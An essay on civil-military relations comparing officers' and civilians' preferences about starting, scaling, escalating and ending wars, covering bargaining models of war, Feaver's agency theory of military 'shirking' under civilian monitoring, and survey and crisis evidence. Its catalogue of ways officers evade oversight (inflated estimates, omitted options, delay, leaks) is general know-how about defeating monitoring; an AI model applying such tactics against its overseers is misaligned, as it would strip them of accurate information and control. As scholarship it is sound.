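# Military versus civilian preferences in decisions to use force

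## Which decisions about force do soldiers and civilians share?

The decision to use force is one of the oldest subjects in civil-military relations, the study of how governments and their armed forces deal with each other. In most states political leaders make the final decision about war, but they depend on officers who know more than they do about weapons, plans and the enemy, and who may want a different outcome. Writers since at least Alexis de Tocqueville in 1835 have disagreed about whether officers' influence makes war more or less likely.

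### Four decisions

A leader who uses force makes at least four choices. The first, initiation, is whether to begin threatening or using force against another state. The second is scale, such as whether to order a few air strikes or an invasion. Once fighting has begun, the leader must also decide whether to escalate, by using more force or widening the conflict, and when to stop. The same officer can be cautious about one of these choices and bold about another, so the labels "hawk" and "dove" miss most of what matters. For example, a general may advise against a war, ask for twice the troops the president had in mind once war looks certain, and later oppose a withdrawal.

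American law gives civilians authority over all four choices. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund armies, and makes the president commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the president sends orders for military operations to the secretary of defense (who since September 2025 has also used the title Secretary of War), who passes them to the combatant commanders. These are four-star officers, each responsible for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as cyber operations.

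The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff outranks every other officer but is not in this chain of command. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* provisions, the chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, serves at the president's pleasure, and may not command any forces. The heads of the services also serve as advisers. If one of them submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it alongside his own. Otherwise the chairman decides how much of the range of military opinion to pass on, though any of the chiefs may advise the president directly after informing the chairman and the secretary.

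No statute separates political decisions from military ones. *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn 2021) traces much of the friction between civilian leaders and officers to this gap. American officers learn the division of labor in Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), in which civilians choose whom to fight and when, and the military decides how. Few civilian leaders accept a fixed line. They think the president decides where it falls and can move it from day to day. Under both views, civilians decide whether to start using force. Decisions about scale and escalation are harder to assign, because a number of troops is both a technical estimate and a political commitment. The two sides also disagree about when to decide. Civilians delay to keep the president's options open, while officers want an early, clear decision so that they can prepare,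 and each side tends to see the other's habit as obstruction.

### What a military does for a leader

Officers inform the leader, recommend a course of action, give or withhold public support, and carry out orders. Each gives them some influence over the decision.

*Militarism* (Van Evera 2001) points out that government agencies control most of the relevant facts on foreign and defense matters, and sometimes nearly all of them. On schools or farming, by contrast, a president can turn to private groups that know as much as the government does. President Kennedy once told aides, in the journalist David Halberstam's paraphrase, that he could not believe a word the military was telling him about Vietnam and had to read the newspapers to find out what was going on.

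Recommendations rest on that information but add a judgment. If a civilian proposes keeping an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast indefinitely to strengthen the diplomats' hand, the president needs an officer to explain how this would affect the fleet's later operations. Officers seldom all give the same advice. When George W. Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, in what became known as the surge, some distinguished officers favored it and others opposed it. Feaver and Kohn therefore distrust the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have used for their recommendations. To a civilian, it can sound like a warning that there is only one recommendation and that the press will hear about it if the civilian refuses.

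That warning works because officers have public standing that politicians often lack. Feaver and Kohn consider it an officer's duty to speak up, which means telling superiors in private what they need to hear. They condemn speaking out, which means taking the disagreement to the press or to influential people with access to it, as a form of pressure. Congress provides a lawful option between these, since its committees require top officers to promise under oath, before confirmation, to give their personal professional opinion when asked. Resigning in protest would be the strongest signal, but the most senior officers almost never do it. Feaver and Kohn want it to stay that way because presidents who feared such resignations would choose compliant generals and stop consulting them candidly.

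The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions make planning the use of force one of a combatant commander's primary duties, along with commanding the forces. The same title of the Code requires every combatant command to have a staff, which includes the officers who gather information, draw up options and write the orders. The president usually chooses from the options these officers wrote. Once the president has chosen, officers must obey legal orders, including ones they think foolish or immoral, and refuse illegal ones.

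Political scientists describe this relationship in terms borrowed from economics. The civilian leader is the principal, who delegates a task, and the military is the agent, who carries it out. Problems arise because the agent usually knows more about the task and may want something different. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civil-military relations in Africa, compares the leader to a car owner who cannot tell what is wrong with the engine and has to ask a mechanic who profits from expensive repairs. Officers who dislike a mission can likewise exaggerate what it would cost, and officers who want to lower their own risk can insist on overwhelming force. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls it shirking when agents follow their own preferences over the principal's, even if they work hard. His definition deliberately sets aside who is right about the war. He and Kohn say civilians have "a right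 to be wrong" because voters can remove them but cannot remove a general.

### Why war is a puzzle, and less of one when leaders do not pay for it

Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the idea that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose explains very little. Fighting destroys things, so two states that could foresee the result of a war would both do better to agree on that result without fighting.

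Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. The same reasoning applies when the odds are uneven. If one state had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 80 from war and its opponent would expect nothing, so both should prefer a split of 85 to 15. If each state is a single rational actor and they still fight, something must be preventing them from reaching such a deal.

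Fearon finds two obstacles to a bargain convincing. Leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and they have reason to bluff about both to get better terms, so talk alone may not reveal which bargains are acceptable. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain. A declining state, for example, may attack a rising one because nothing can hold the rising state to today's bargain once it is stronger. Fearon considers a third obstacle, that some prizes cannot be divided, logically sound but rarely decisive, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another.

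All of this treats the state as one actor that feels all of its own costs. Real leaders often do not. They may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, a mechanism that Fearon leaves out of his analysis while calling it very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, built a model around it. They treat the country as the principal and the leader as its agent, and define political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war just as the whole country would. In the absence of a deal, a leader wants war when

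B × p × G × w₂ > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w₁

Here p is the chance of winning, w₁ and w₂ are the wealth of the leader's own country and of the enemy, C is the fraction of its wealth that war costs each country, and G is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. If both countries have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with C at 10 percent and G at 20 percent, the leader's country as a whole expects to gain 10 and lose 20. The leader therefore wants war only if B is greater than 2.

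Bargaining can still prevent war. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, with a bias of 1, any payment between about 3.3 and 10 from the unbiased side leaves both leaders better off than war, provided that the recipient can be held to the treaty. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want to fight and no payment can prevent war. Bias can also fall below 1, as when an elected leader expects to lose office after a defeat. A moderately biased leader can benefit a country because the threat of war extracts concessions, which gives citizens a reason to choose such leaders.

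Jackson and Morelli's model has one decision maker per country. They mention generals only as possible rulers, who might gain power from a war or value it for keeping their troops busy. Under civilian control, officers do not make the decision, but they also have private stakes in it. They and their subordinates risk death, and a war may bring them promotions or ruin the force they spent their careers building. The classic writers disagree about whether these stakes make officers more reluctant or more eager than the leader to go to war.

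### The cautious soldier and the offensive-minded army

Huntington describes the military officer as a professional with specialized expertise, who accepts civilian authority in return for autonomy in military matters and takes a bleak, conservative view of international politics. He held that officers had been reluctant to fight and, on the whole, more dovish than civilians. One Tsarist officer complained that war "spoils the armies", and American naval officers thought the Civil War had ruined the navy. Later scholars put more weight on combat experience, arguing that people who have seen combat recommend it only when the prospects of success are very good.

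In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz thought that the line between war and peace was fading and that armies were becoming more like constabularies, or police-like forces. Officers would therefore need to be politically aware and adopt many of their society's values. If he was right, military and civilian preferences should differ less than Huntington supposed, and it should matter less whether a leader listens to soldiers or civilians.

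The opposing tradition starts from officers' careers and budgets. Tocqueville argued that officers want promotion, that promotions come when armies grow, and that armies grow in wartime. Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1919 that past wars had created military establishments that then created the wars they needed. Van Evera rejects this simple version because he finds no evidence that militaries profit from war or believe that they do. In his account, officers want size, wealth, autonomy and prestige for their organization. They try to convince civilians that force is needed, not that they should start a war, but their arguments make enemies look more hostile and conquest look easier than they are, and civilians may act on those arguments. Officers may also come to believe the arguments themselves, which Van Evera calls blowback.

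There is better evidence that militaries want larger budgets than that this desire affects decisions to use force. A 1971 study that Van Evera cites found that the US military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War. In interwar Japan, the army wanted to confront the Soviet Union and the navy wanted to advance south, each choosing the enemy that justified its own budget.

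The most specific part of the charge is that soldiers prefer to attack. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, describes how European armies before 1914 adopted offensive plans although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued mathematically that better guns favored the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute; if everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage becomes 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the attackers are walking across open ground. Such beliefs are dangerous because they lead governments to expect large territorial gains from a small lead in mobilization. Governments then hurry, hide their plans and leave diplomats little time.

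In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder studied French, German and Russian planning before 1914 and concludes that biases within the military organizations encouraged offensive postures even where the motive was self-defense. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen explains doctrine by both organizational interests and the balance of power between states. Part of his argument, as the Niskanen Center summarizes it, is that armies face uncertainty because they rarely get to practice realistically and must destroy another organization that is trying to destroy them. Doctrine helps them manage this uncertainty, and an army that attacks can at least start the war according to its own plan.

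Militaries have been more hawkish than civilian leaders in some cases and more cautious in others. German officers pressed their government for war in 1905, 1909, 1912 and 1914, and the Israeli military was more hawkish than the cabinet before the wars of 1956 and 1967. But Hitler's generals were more cautious than the Nazi leadership, the chief of the Italian general staff advised Mussolini against war in 1940, and Soviet commanders opposed the intervention in Afghanistan. Van Evera concludes that there is no clear pattern of innate military hawkishness, but he reaches that conclusion by setting aside the states with the most warlike armies, including Germany and Japan, as victims of blowback. He also concedes that neither he nor Huntington had surveyed the full record.

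The two traditions conflict less than they seem to when the four decisions are considered separately. An officer can oppose starting a war and still want a large force, an offensive plan and more troops when the first ones fail. Van Evera himself similarly expects officers to be pessimistic in peacetime about possible wars but too optimistic about wars already under way, so that they favor prolonging lost or stalemated ones. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, raises the possibility that caution comes from civilian oversight rather than the profession itself, because officers who would otherwise promote force might hold back when leaders can punish them if it fails.

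So it is unclear whether officers restrain leaders or push them toward using force, at which of the four decisions they do so, and how often leaders change course as a result. This matters in practice because an AI system that did what the leader using it wanted, and had no aims of its own about the decision, could take over much of the officers' work of informing, recommending and turning orders into plans. Replacing officers in this work would also remove any restraint or pressure that came from their own preferences, which could make leaders more or less prone to war.

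## What does it mean for a military to shirk?

An officer who disagrees with the president about a war may still carry out the president's policy faithfully. How much the disagreement matters depends on whether officers act on it. Peter Feaver's agency theory, presented in the article *Crisis as Shirking* (1998) and then in the book *Armed Servants* (2003), is the leading attempt to explain when they do. *Armed Servants* treats obedience as a calculation in which officers consider whether civilians are likely to catch and punish them for following their own preferences.

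### Monitoring, working and punishment

In the theory, civilians first decide what they want and how closely to monitor the military. Officers, who have some idea of how closely civilians are watching, then decide whether to work or shirk. If they shirk, civilians may find out and may then punish them. Each side chooses with the other's likely response in mind.

In Feaver's account, as *Agency Theory* describes it, civilians want officers to do their work competently, but they also want to make the important decisions themselves, choose which decisions to leave to officers, and keep officers from weakening civilian authority in the long run. A general who won a war by pursuing objectives that the president had rejected would therefore be shirking. Swain (2014) writes in *About Face* that Feaver also counted incompetence as shirking in his 1998 article. That stretches the idea, since an incompetent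 officer may want the same things as the president.

Feaver assumes that officers have three kinds of preferences. They want policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. They want autonomy, meaning little civilian interference in military affairs. They also want to behave honorably, which usually makes them more willing to obey.

Civilians can monitor these officers in several ways. The mildest is to choose carefully whom to promote. They can also rely on what political scientists call "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who have their own reasons to report misconduct. "Police patrols", such as audits, hearings and mandatory reports, are more intrusive because civilians look for problems themselves. Civilians can go further and write the rules of engagement or parts of the war plan, or take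 a task away from the military altogether. All of this takes time and political effort, and civilians who know little about operations can harm those operations by interfering. Because officers dislike close monitoring, civilians can offer to relax it as a reward for good behavior.

Punishments include closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank), court-martial, and informal measures such as a rebuke or loss of access to the president. In economic models of principals and agents, punishment usually follows automatically once the principal detects shirking. Feaver drops this assumption because a president who catches a general shirking may be unwilling to accept the political damage that punishment would cause.

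### When shirking pays

Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, state the resulting condition in words. Officers shirk when

gain from getting their way > chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty

The gain is how much better officers do by following their own preferences than by following the civilians'. The chance of punishment is the chance that civilians will punish shirking once they detect it. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 30, on a scale officers use to compare a policy they like with damage to their careers.

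| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Officers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | Shirk |
| Close | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Work |
| Close | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | Shirk |

If detected shirking has a 0.5 chance of being punished, civilians need to detect it slightly more than two-thirds of the time before officers will work. If the chance is 0.3, the expected penalty is only 9 even when civilians detect every case, so no amount of monitoring is enough.

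A smaller disagreement has the same effect as a larger penalty. If officers gained only 2 from getting their way, they would work even under loose monitoring. An obedient AI has no aims of its own, so it would gain nothing by shirking and would work under any monitoring.

Civilians also have to decide whether close monitoring is worthwhile. Suppose that shirking reduces the president's payoff by 6 and close monitoring reduces it by 2. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, close monitoring makes officers work instead of shirk, and the president gains 4 overall. If the chance is 0.3, officers shirk even when closely monitored, and the president is 2 worse off than without the monitoring. Close monitoring would then be worthwhile only if the president could correct some of the shirking after discovering it, for example by overruling a commander who was quietly changing the plan.

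### From MacArthur to Powell

Feaver uses this framework to explain why American civil-military relations were calmer during the Cold War than after it. Huntington had expected trouble because he thought a liberal society facing a long Soviet threat would have to become more conservative and give its officers more autonomy. Instead, the country became more individualistic, with the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and more rights protected by courts. Civilians kept interfering in military affairs, but officers mostly obeyed.

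According to Feaver, as summarized in Owens (2003), *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilian and military preferences were far apart, but civilians could monitor officers easily and officers expected to be punished for shirking. That expectation came largely from Harry Truman's firing of General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. MacArthur had publicly attacked Truman's decision to fight a limited war after China intervened. If an unpopular president could remove a popular hero, other officers could not count on popularity to protect them.

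Other evidence supports the claim that Cold War officers obeyed despite wide disagreement. Swain notes that nearly all the main army field commanders in Korea resented Truman's objectives. In Vietnam, President Johnson imposed restrictive rules of engagement and sometimes chose bombing targets himself, an extremely intrusive form of monitoring.

Feaver argues that the disagreement widened in the 1990s while the expected punishment fell. Bill Clinton had a poor relationship with the military from the start, partly because he was accused of dodging the Vietnam draft. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when Clinton took office, was popular and politically skilled, and the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had strengthened his position. Powell had already argued publicly against intervention in Bosnia while civilians were still debating it. Sulmasy and Yoo say that Clinton could not punish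 officers like Powell. Civilians still monitored the military closely. New communications gave officials in Washington current information about operations, and civilians picked bombing targets in the Kosovo campaign. The 1990s therefore fit the last row of the table, in which civilians monitor closely and officers shirk anyway.

The explanation fits both periods, but two periods are too few to test it well. The political scientist Michael Desch argues that civilian control is weakest when a country faces little outside danger, which also predicts more trouble after the Soviet Union collapsed. The president's political weakness cannot fully explain the trouble, because Truman was also weak and still fired MacArthur.

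Scholars dispute even the basic facts about the 1990s. Owens repeats Feaver's finding that civilians monitored the military intrusively in those years, but writes a few lines later that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton. Nielsen reports that scholars never reached a consensus on how serious the problem was. Swain proposes that shirking is more likely under Republican presidents, but he does not test the idea, and it fits poorly with the 1990s, when the best-known clashes took place under a Democrat.

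### Resisting a war without disobeying

Officers who want to stop or reshape a war rarely need to refuse an order, because they have quieter methods that civilians find hard to detect or punish.

The simplest way for a military to shirk is to inflate its estimate of the troops, time or casualties an operation would involve, as Sulmasy and Yoo think officers did when planning for Somalia and Haiti. Civilians lack the expertise to check such figures, and if the president decides against a war because of a high estimate, nobody learns whether the estimate was right.

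Officers usually write the president's options, so they can also leave out a course of action they dislike. They can limit a president's choices years in advance, too. After Vietnam, the military reorganized to rely more heavily on reserves. Presidents then found it difficult to fight abroad without calling up reservists, and people expected this to make them build broad public support first. Feaver counts this as a way for the military to get what it prefers, although no officer disobeyed an order.

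A third method is delay, which officials call slow-rolling. Civilians can see that a plan is late, but they may not know whether officers are waiting for a clear objective or hoping that the president will lose interest.

Leaks create a different problem, because they are public but civilians may be unable to identify the leaker. Anonymous complaints about Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appeared widely in the press before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Owens counts them as shirking. Officers can also use leaks to make threats. When Clinton tried to end the ban on gay people serving in the military, officers leaked warnings of mass resignations.

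In that dispute officers also lobbied Congress to write the ban into law, and within months Clinton settled for the compromise known as "Don't Ask, Don't Tell". Appeals to Congress are hard to punish because it has a right to officers' honest opinions. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the administration was sending too few troops to occupy Iraq. Pentagon officials quickly repudiated him, but he had answered to Congress, which also oversees the military.

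Closer monitoring may reduce officers' freedom during an operation but make the dispute over its scale more important. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as new technology lets presidents watch operations more closely, officers see their autonomy disappearing, and the two sides bargain more over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis.

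### Frank advice and the right to be wrong

An officer can give unwelcome advice without shirking. Suppose an officer believes that an invasion needs 200,000 troops and says so, and the president drops the plan. The officer is working, because the president would want an honest estimate. If the officer believes that 100,000 would be enough but says 200,000 to make the president drop the plan, the officer is shirking. The two cases differ in what the officer believes, which civilians usually cannot observe. They can ask other officers for estimates or examine the assumptions behind the figure, but disagreement would not prove that the officer was dishonest, because honest experts also disagree.

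Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers may argue strenuously before the president decides, but after that Feaver prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking". Because his argument rests on civilians' authority rather than on their having better judgment, it applies even when a false estimate from officers would have prevented a disastrous war.

Eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs endorsed the principle in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022). They added that civilians should give officers ample opportunity to voice doubts, describe military advice accurately in public, and take responsibility for the consequences. However, Dunlap (2023), a retired Air Force general who has criticized the letter, identifies Feaver and one of the signers, former chairman Martin Dempsey, as the people behind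 it, so it is not independent support for Feaver's view.

The right to be wrong also requires more of officers than obedience. In the essay that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, Feaver and Kohn say it includes the right to hear workable options that fit the president's preferences, even if those options only show the president how difficult the preferred course would be. Officers must also recognize when they have made their case and should stop. Many junior officers expect their superiors to go beyond advising and insist on certain policies. Feaver and Kohn attribute this partly to H. R. McMaster's history of the Vietnam War, *Dereliction of Duty*, which they say has been misread to mean that the Joint Chiefs should have resigned when civilians ignored their advice.

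The duty to obey ends when an order is illegal, but legality can be disputed. Military lawyers opposed the Bush administration's plan to try terrorism suspects before special military commissions and preferred ordinary courts-martial. Sulmasy and Yoo discuss the lawyers' resistance as a principal-agent problem. Yoo was not a neutral observer, because he had helped to develop the administration's legal positions as a Justice Department official. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions. Officers whose legal doubts a court later shared do not fit easily into a theory in which shirking means only failing to do what the president wanted.

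### Professional norms as a rival explanation

Many officers would say that they obey because obedience is part of their profession, whatever the chance of punishment. Huntington explains obedience the same way, but his argument is circular because he defines a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to carry out the wishes of legitimate civilian authorities. As *Agency Theory* points out, he can avoid this circularity by saying that officers obey in exchange for autonomy, but then his account describes a bargain much like Feaver's.

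Feaver includes professional norms by treating honor as one of the officers' preferences. In the worked example, an officer who would gain 10 from a preferred policy might count the dishonor of deceiving the president as a loss of 8. The net gain would be 2, which is less than the expected penalty of 3 under loose monitoring, so the officer would work.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove. If officers obey when nobody is watching, a defender of the theory can say that the officers value honor highly. That explanation can be tested only if researchers measure how much officers value honor separately from whether they obey, for example by asking officers what they consider acceptable and checking whether their answers predict their conduct.

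Norms also affect whether civilians can punish a military. Feaver accepts that they can do so only if the military is willing to be punished, since officers control the weapons. In a country with a history of coups, trying to fire a general may cause another one. Feaver therefore doubts that his theory would apply to such countries without major changes. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic about Africa, because regional organizations can punish a military when its own government cannot. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community intervened in Lesotho in response to a suspected coup, and the African Union excluded Mauritania after its coup in 2005. The Mauritanian coup still succeeded, so the threat of regional punishment probably does not replace a habit of accepting civilian authority.

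Expected punishment and professional norms are therefore partly complementary. Norms make punishment possible, and they may lead many officers to obey without thinking about it. The calculation in Feaver's theory probably matters most for officers who care strongly about a decision and can resist in a way they do not consider dishonorable, such as giving a pessimistic estimate.

### When do civilians punish?

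Feaver's explanation of the 1990s relies heavily on the chance of punishment, but his model does not explain what determines that chance. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, tried to explain it by comparing Truman's dispute with MacArthur and Clinton's dispute with Powell over gay service members. They concluded that it depends on how important the issue is to the civilian leader and whether the leader has military support for the punishment. Truman had the backing of the Joint Chiefs when he fired MacArthur, while Clinton had no such support against Powell.

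This explains why one politically weak president punished a general and another did not, but the evidence is thin. Bessner and Lorber derived both factors from the two cases that the factors are supposed to explain, and only the MacArthur case concerned a war. They also chose cases with little doubt that the general had been insubordinate, while most shirking is ambiguous.

If their second factor is right, civilian control is harder because officers have some influence over whether civilians punish them. A president would need support from some generals to act against another. If all the senior officers agree with the offender, the chance of punishment might be too low for any monitoring to work.

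Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, explains why presidents hesitate to punish shirking. In polls during the Iraq War, an average of 76 percent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military, compared with 40 percent for the presidency. Firing a general can therefore hurt the president more than tolerating the shirking. Even when officers do nothing wrong, news that they disagree with the president can be damaging.

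Presidents respond by trying to avoid the confrontation. Payne draws on interviews with officials and commanders to identify four strategies that George W. Bush and Barack Obama used during the Iraq War. They deferred to officers on the broad direction of the war, traded concessions over troop numbers, sought advice from people who agreed with them, and arranged for the military to recommend what the presidents already wanted. Payne's evidence comes from one war, but it adds a step to Feaver's sequence. The president may change the policy or the advisers before officers decide whether to shirk, so that the officers have less reason to do so.

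The Iraq surge is an example, since Bush's key commanders recommended against it. Feaver, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, argues in *The Right to Be Right* (2011) that there would have been no surge if Bush had deferred to them. But he also thinks that if Bush had simply overruled them, the generals might have revolted publicly and destroyed political support for the plan. Bush instead combined pressure with accommodation. So a president may have to bargain with his commanders to exercise his right to make the decision, even a wrong one.

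### More than one principal and more than one agent

Feaver's basic model has one civilian principal and one military agent, but the United States has both a president and a Congress, which often disagree. The political scientist Deborah Avant argues that this gives American officers more leeway than British officers, because in Britain the same party or coalition usually controls both the government and the legislature. American officers can take a dispute with the president to Congress and find allies who will protect them.

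Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this claim in three disputes where the president and Congress were divided. In the first, the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft and the Obama administration agreed, but Congress blocked the plan. In the second, the Air Force wanted to keep control of space operations. Congress also resisted a separate Space Force for two years, but President Trump pressed for one and Congress eventually approved it. The Air Force got the policy it wanted only in the third dispute, in the early 1990s, over ending the ban on women flying in combat. Harnly concludes that divided principals do not reliably give the military more autonomy, and that officers sometimes do not want it.

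Her cases show that an ally in one branch is not enough when the other branch can block the policy. They are weaker evidence about war, because all three concerned equipment, organization or personnel, on which Congress writes detailed laws. Once a president orders an air strike, Congress has few quick ways to stop it. An officer's ally in Congress can still hold hearings and publicize doubts, which makes both the strike and punishing the officer politically riskier for the president.

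Feaver treats the civilians inside a defense ministry as an extension of the principal, but Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, argues that they are a second agent, with expertise and influence of their own. In Brazil, which created its defense ministry only in 1999, officers dominate the ministry and few civilians can offer an alternative view. France and the United States have a more even balance. A leader with a strong civilian staff has a second source of estimates and options, which should make military shirking easier to detect. But the civilian staff may have its own preferences, and the leader then has to monitor both the staff and the military.

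The military is not a single agent either. In the article *Principled Agents* and the book *Four Guardians* (2018), Jeffrey Donnithorne argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have different cultures and interpret vague policies differently. He calls their officers principled agents because they follow their service's beliefs about what is right more than their own interests. He also says that Feaver pays too little attention to the difference between advising on a policy and carrying it out. While advising, officers bargain over what Donnithorne calls implementation slack, their freedom to carry out the policy as they see fit. For example, an officer might accept a war in exchange for control over how to fight it.

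In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, Army strategist Jim Golby finds the idea of implementation slack valuable but the larger theory incomplete. Donnithorne assumes that officers always comply and differ only over how. Golby points out that senior officers sometimes want to avoid a mission altogether. A service's principles can also be wrong for the problem it faces. Donnithorne's two case studies concern military organization and date from before or during the passage of Goldwater-Nichols, which greatly reduced the power of the separate services. They illustrate his theory but do little to test it, and they don't show whether service culture still affects decisions to use force.

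### What did the civilians want?

To say that an officer shirked, a researcher has to know what the civilian leader wanted. Leaders often have good reasons to keep this unclear, since an ambiguous objective lets them change course later. They may also change their minds during the debate, sometimes because of the military's advice. If a president first favors an air campaign and later rejects it, the officers who argued against it may have persuaded the president honestly, misled the president, or had no effect.

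During Donald Trump's first term, it was hard to tell which statements expressed the president's wishes. Feaver and Kohn describe two policy processes. One produced formal documents, including a National Security Strategy that emphasized allies, which Trump showed little sign of taking seriously. The other consisted largely of Trump's tweets, which often contradicted decisions officials had already worked out. Officials had to remind each other that a tweet was not an order, but it was evidence of what the president intended. An officer who followed the written strategy and ignored the tweets could have been working or shirking, depending on which one a researcher took as the president's real preference. Donnithorne raises the related question of whether an agent who fails at an impossible task has shirked.

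The strategies that Payne describes obscure the evidence further. If a president defers to officers by adopting their position before announcing a decision, the officers appear to be working when they carry it out, although the policy was theirs. If the president has chosen advisers who already agree, the record shows no conflict, and a researcher may conclude that officers and civilians wanted the same thing. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring preferences outside the bargaining, for instance by asking officers and civilians the same questions about when to use force.

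## Are American officers slower to start wars and quicker to escalate them?

Many scholars settle the argument between Huntington and his critics by saying that American officers are slow to recommend force, but want more of it than civilians do once the president has decided to use it. Journalists call a similar view the Powell Doctrine, after Colin Powell, who wanted the United States to use force rarely but decisively. The claims about caution and escalation need separate tests.

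### Advice in Cold War crises

*Soldiers, Statesmen and Cold War Crises* (Betts 1991, first published in 1977) compares the advice that American officers and leading civilians gave presidents on the use of force after the Second World War. It covers twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, in crises that included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Betts judged whether the officers' recommendations were more aggressive than the civilians', less aggressive, or about the same.

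Betts found that officers disagreed among themselves about whether to intervene, much as civilians did, and were seldom the most eager to do so. Once American forces were fighting, officers more often than civilians wanted to use more force and to use it sooner. In Vietnam, for example, President Johnson increased the bombing of the North in steps, hoping that the threat of worse to come would make its leaders negotiate. The Joint Chiefs wanted a fast, heavy campaign and kept asking him to lift restrictions on targets.

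This evidence supports the claim about escalation better than the claim about caution. Officers may be no keener on a war than the leading civilians and still be just as quick to start one. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs were clearly bolder than President Kennedy. They recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, but he chose a blockade.

The answer also depends on an officer's service and position. Army leaders tended to be warier of intervention than leaders of the Navy and Air Force. When Vietnamese communist forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored American air strikes. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, argued that air power would not be enough and that his soldiers would have to follow. Field commanders tended to want more force than the chiefs in Washington. The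 best-known example is MacArthur's dispute with Truman, in which the Joint Chiefs sided with the president.

Advice given in real crises is valuable evidence because officers knew the president might act on it. For the same reason, some may have inflated their estimates to discourage the president from using force.

Ten escalation decisions are also too few to rule out chance. If officers and civilians were equally likely to be the more aggressive side, officers would be more aggressive in at least seven of ten decisions about 17 percent of the time. Decisions within a single war are also not independent, because many of the same people make them.

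The comparison is also difficult because many of the civilians in these crises had served in the military. Truman had commanded an artillery battery in the First World War, Kennedy had commanded a torpedo boat in the Second, and Eisenhower had been a five-star general. In a comment on *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), by Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi, Betts later wrote that mobilization for the Second World War and the Cold War had put a large share of Americans through military service, and that the end of this shared experience made differences between civilian and military attitudes politically critical. If he is right, Cold War records understate how far officers differ from civilians who never served.

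### What officers and civilians said in 1998 and 1999

The Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a research consortium, made that comparison directly in fall 1998 and spring 1999, when it surveyed officers, prominent civilians and the general public about foreign policy and civil-military relations. Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, call it the most comprehensive survey to date of American views on civil-military relations. The officers were promising and in mid-career, and some could expect to be advising presidents ten or twenty years later.

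Feaver and Gelpi, a fellow political scientist, used these answers in *Choosing Your Battles* and found that civilians who had never served were more willing than officers to use force. The historian Andrew Bacevich, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, notes that the gap was widest when the issue did not directly involve vital national interests. For example, Feaver and Gelpi report in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* (2013) that prominent civilians without military experience were five times as likely as officers to say that using the military to meet humanitarian needs abroad was "very important". Most officers did not reject such missions but tended to call them "somewhat important".

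According to a review of the book, also titled *Choosing Your Battles* (2006), officers gave more support than civilians to the traditional foreign policy goals of the Cold War, while civilians were readier to add human rights missions. So officers and civilians disagreed partly about what the military is for, not only about how willing they were to fight. An officer who was lukewarm about sending troops to Haiti might have been quite ready to defend South Korea.

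Survey respondents also chose whether the United States should use force incrementally, with constraints that reduce the risk of escalation, or decisively, to win a total victory. Officers preferred decisive force, while civilians who had never served were far more likely to favor constraints. The groups differed more sharply on this question than on when to intervene.

Nobody was deciding whether to go to war, so officers had no reason to exaggerate the force they wanted as a way of preventing one. This makes their preference for decisive force harder to dismiss as a bargaining tactic than the advice Betts studied. But the question is about how much force to use, not whether to escalate. A general who would send 300,000 troops at the outset might rather withdraw a failing force of 50,000 than reinforce it.

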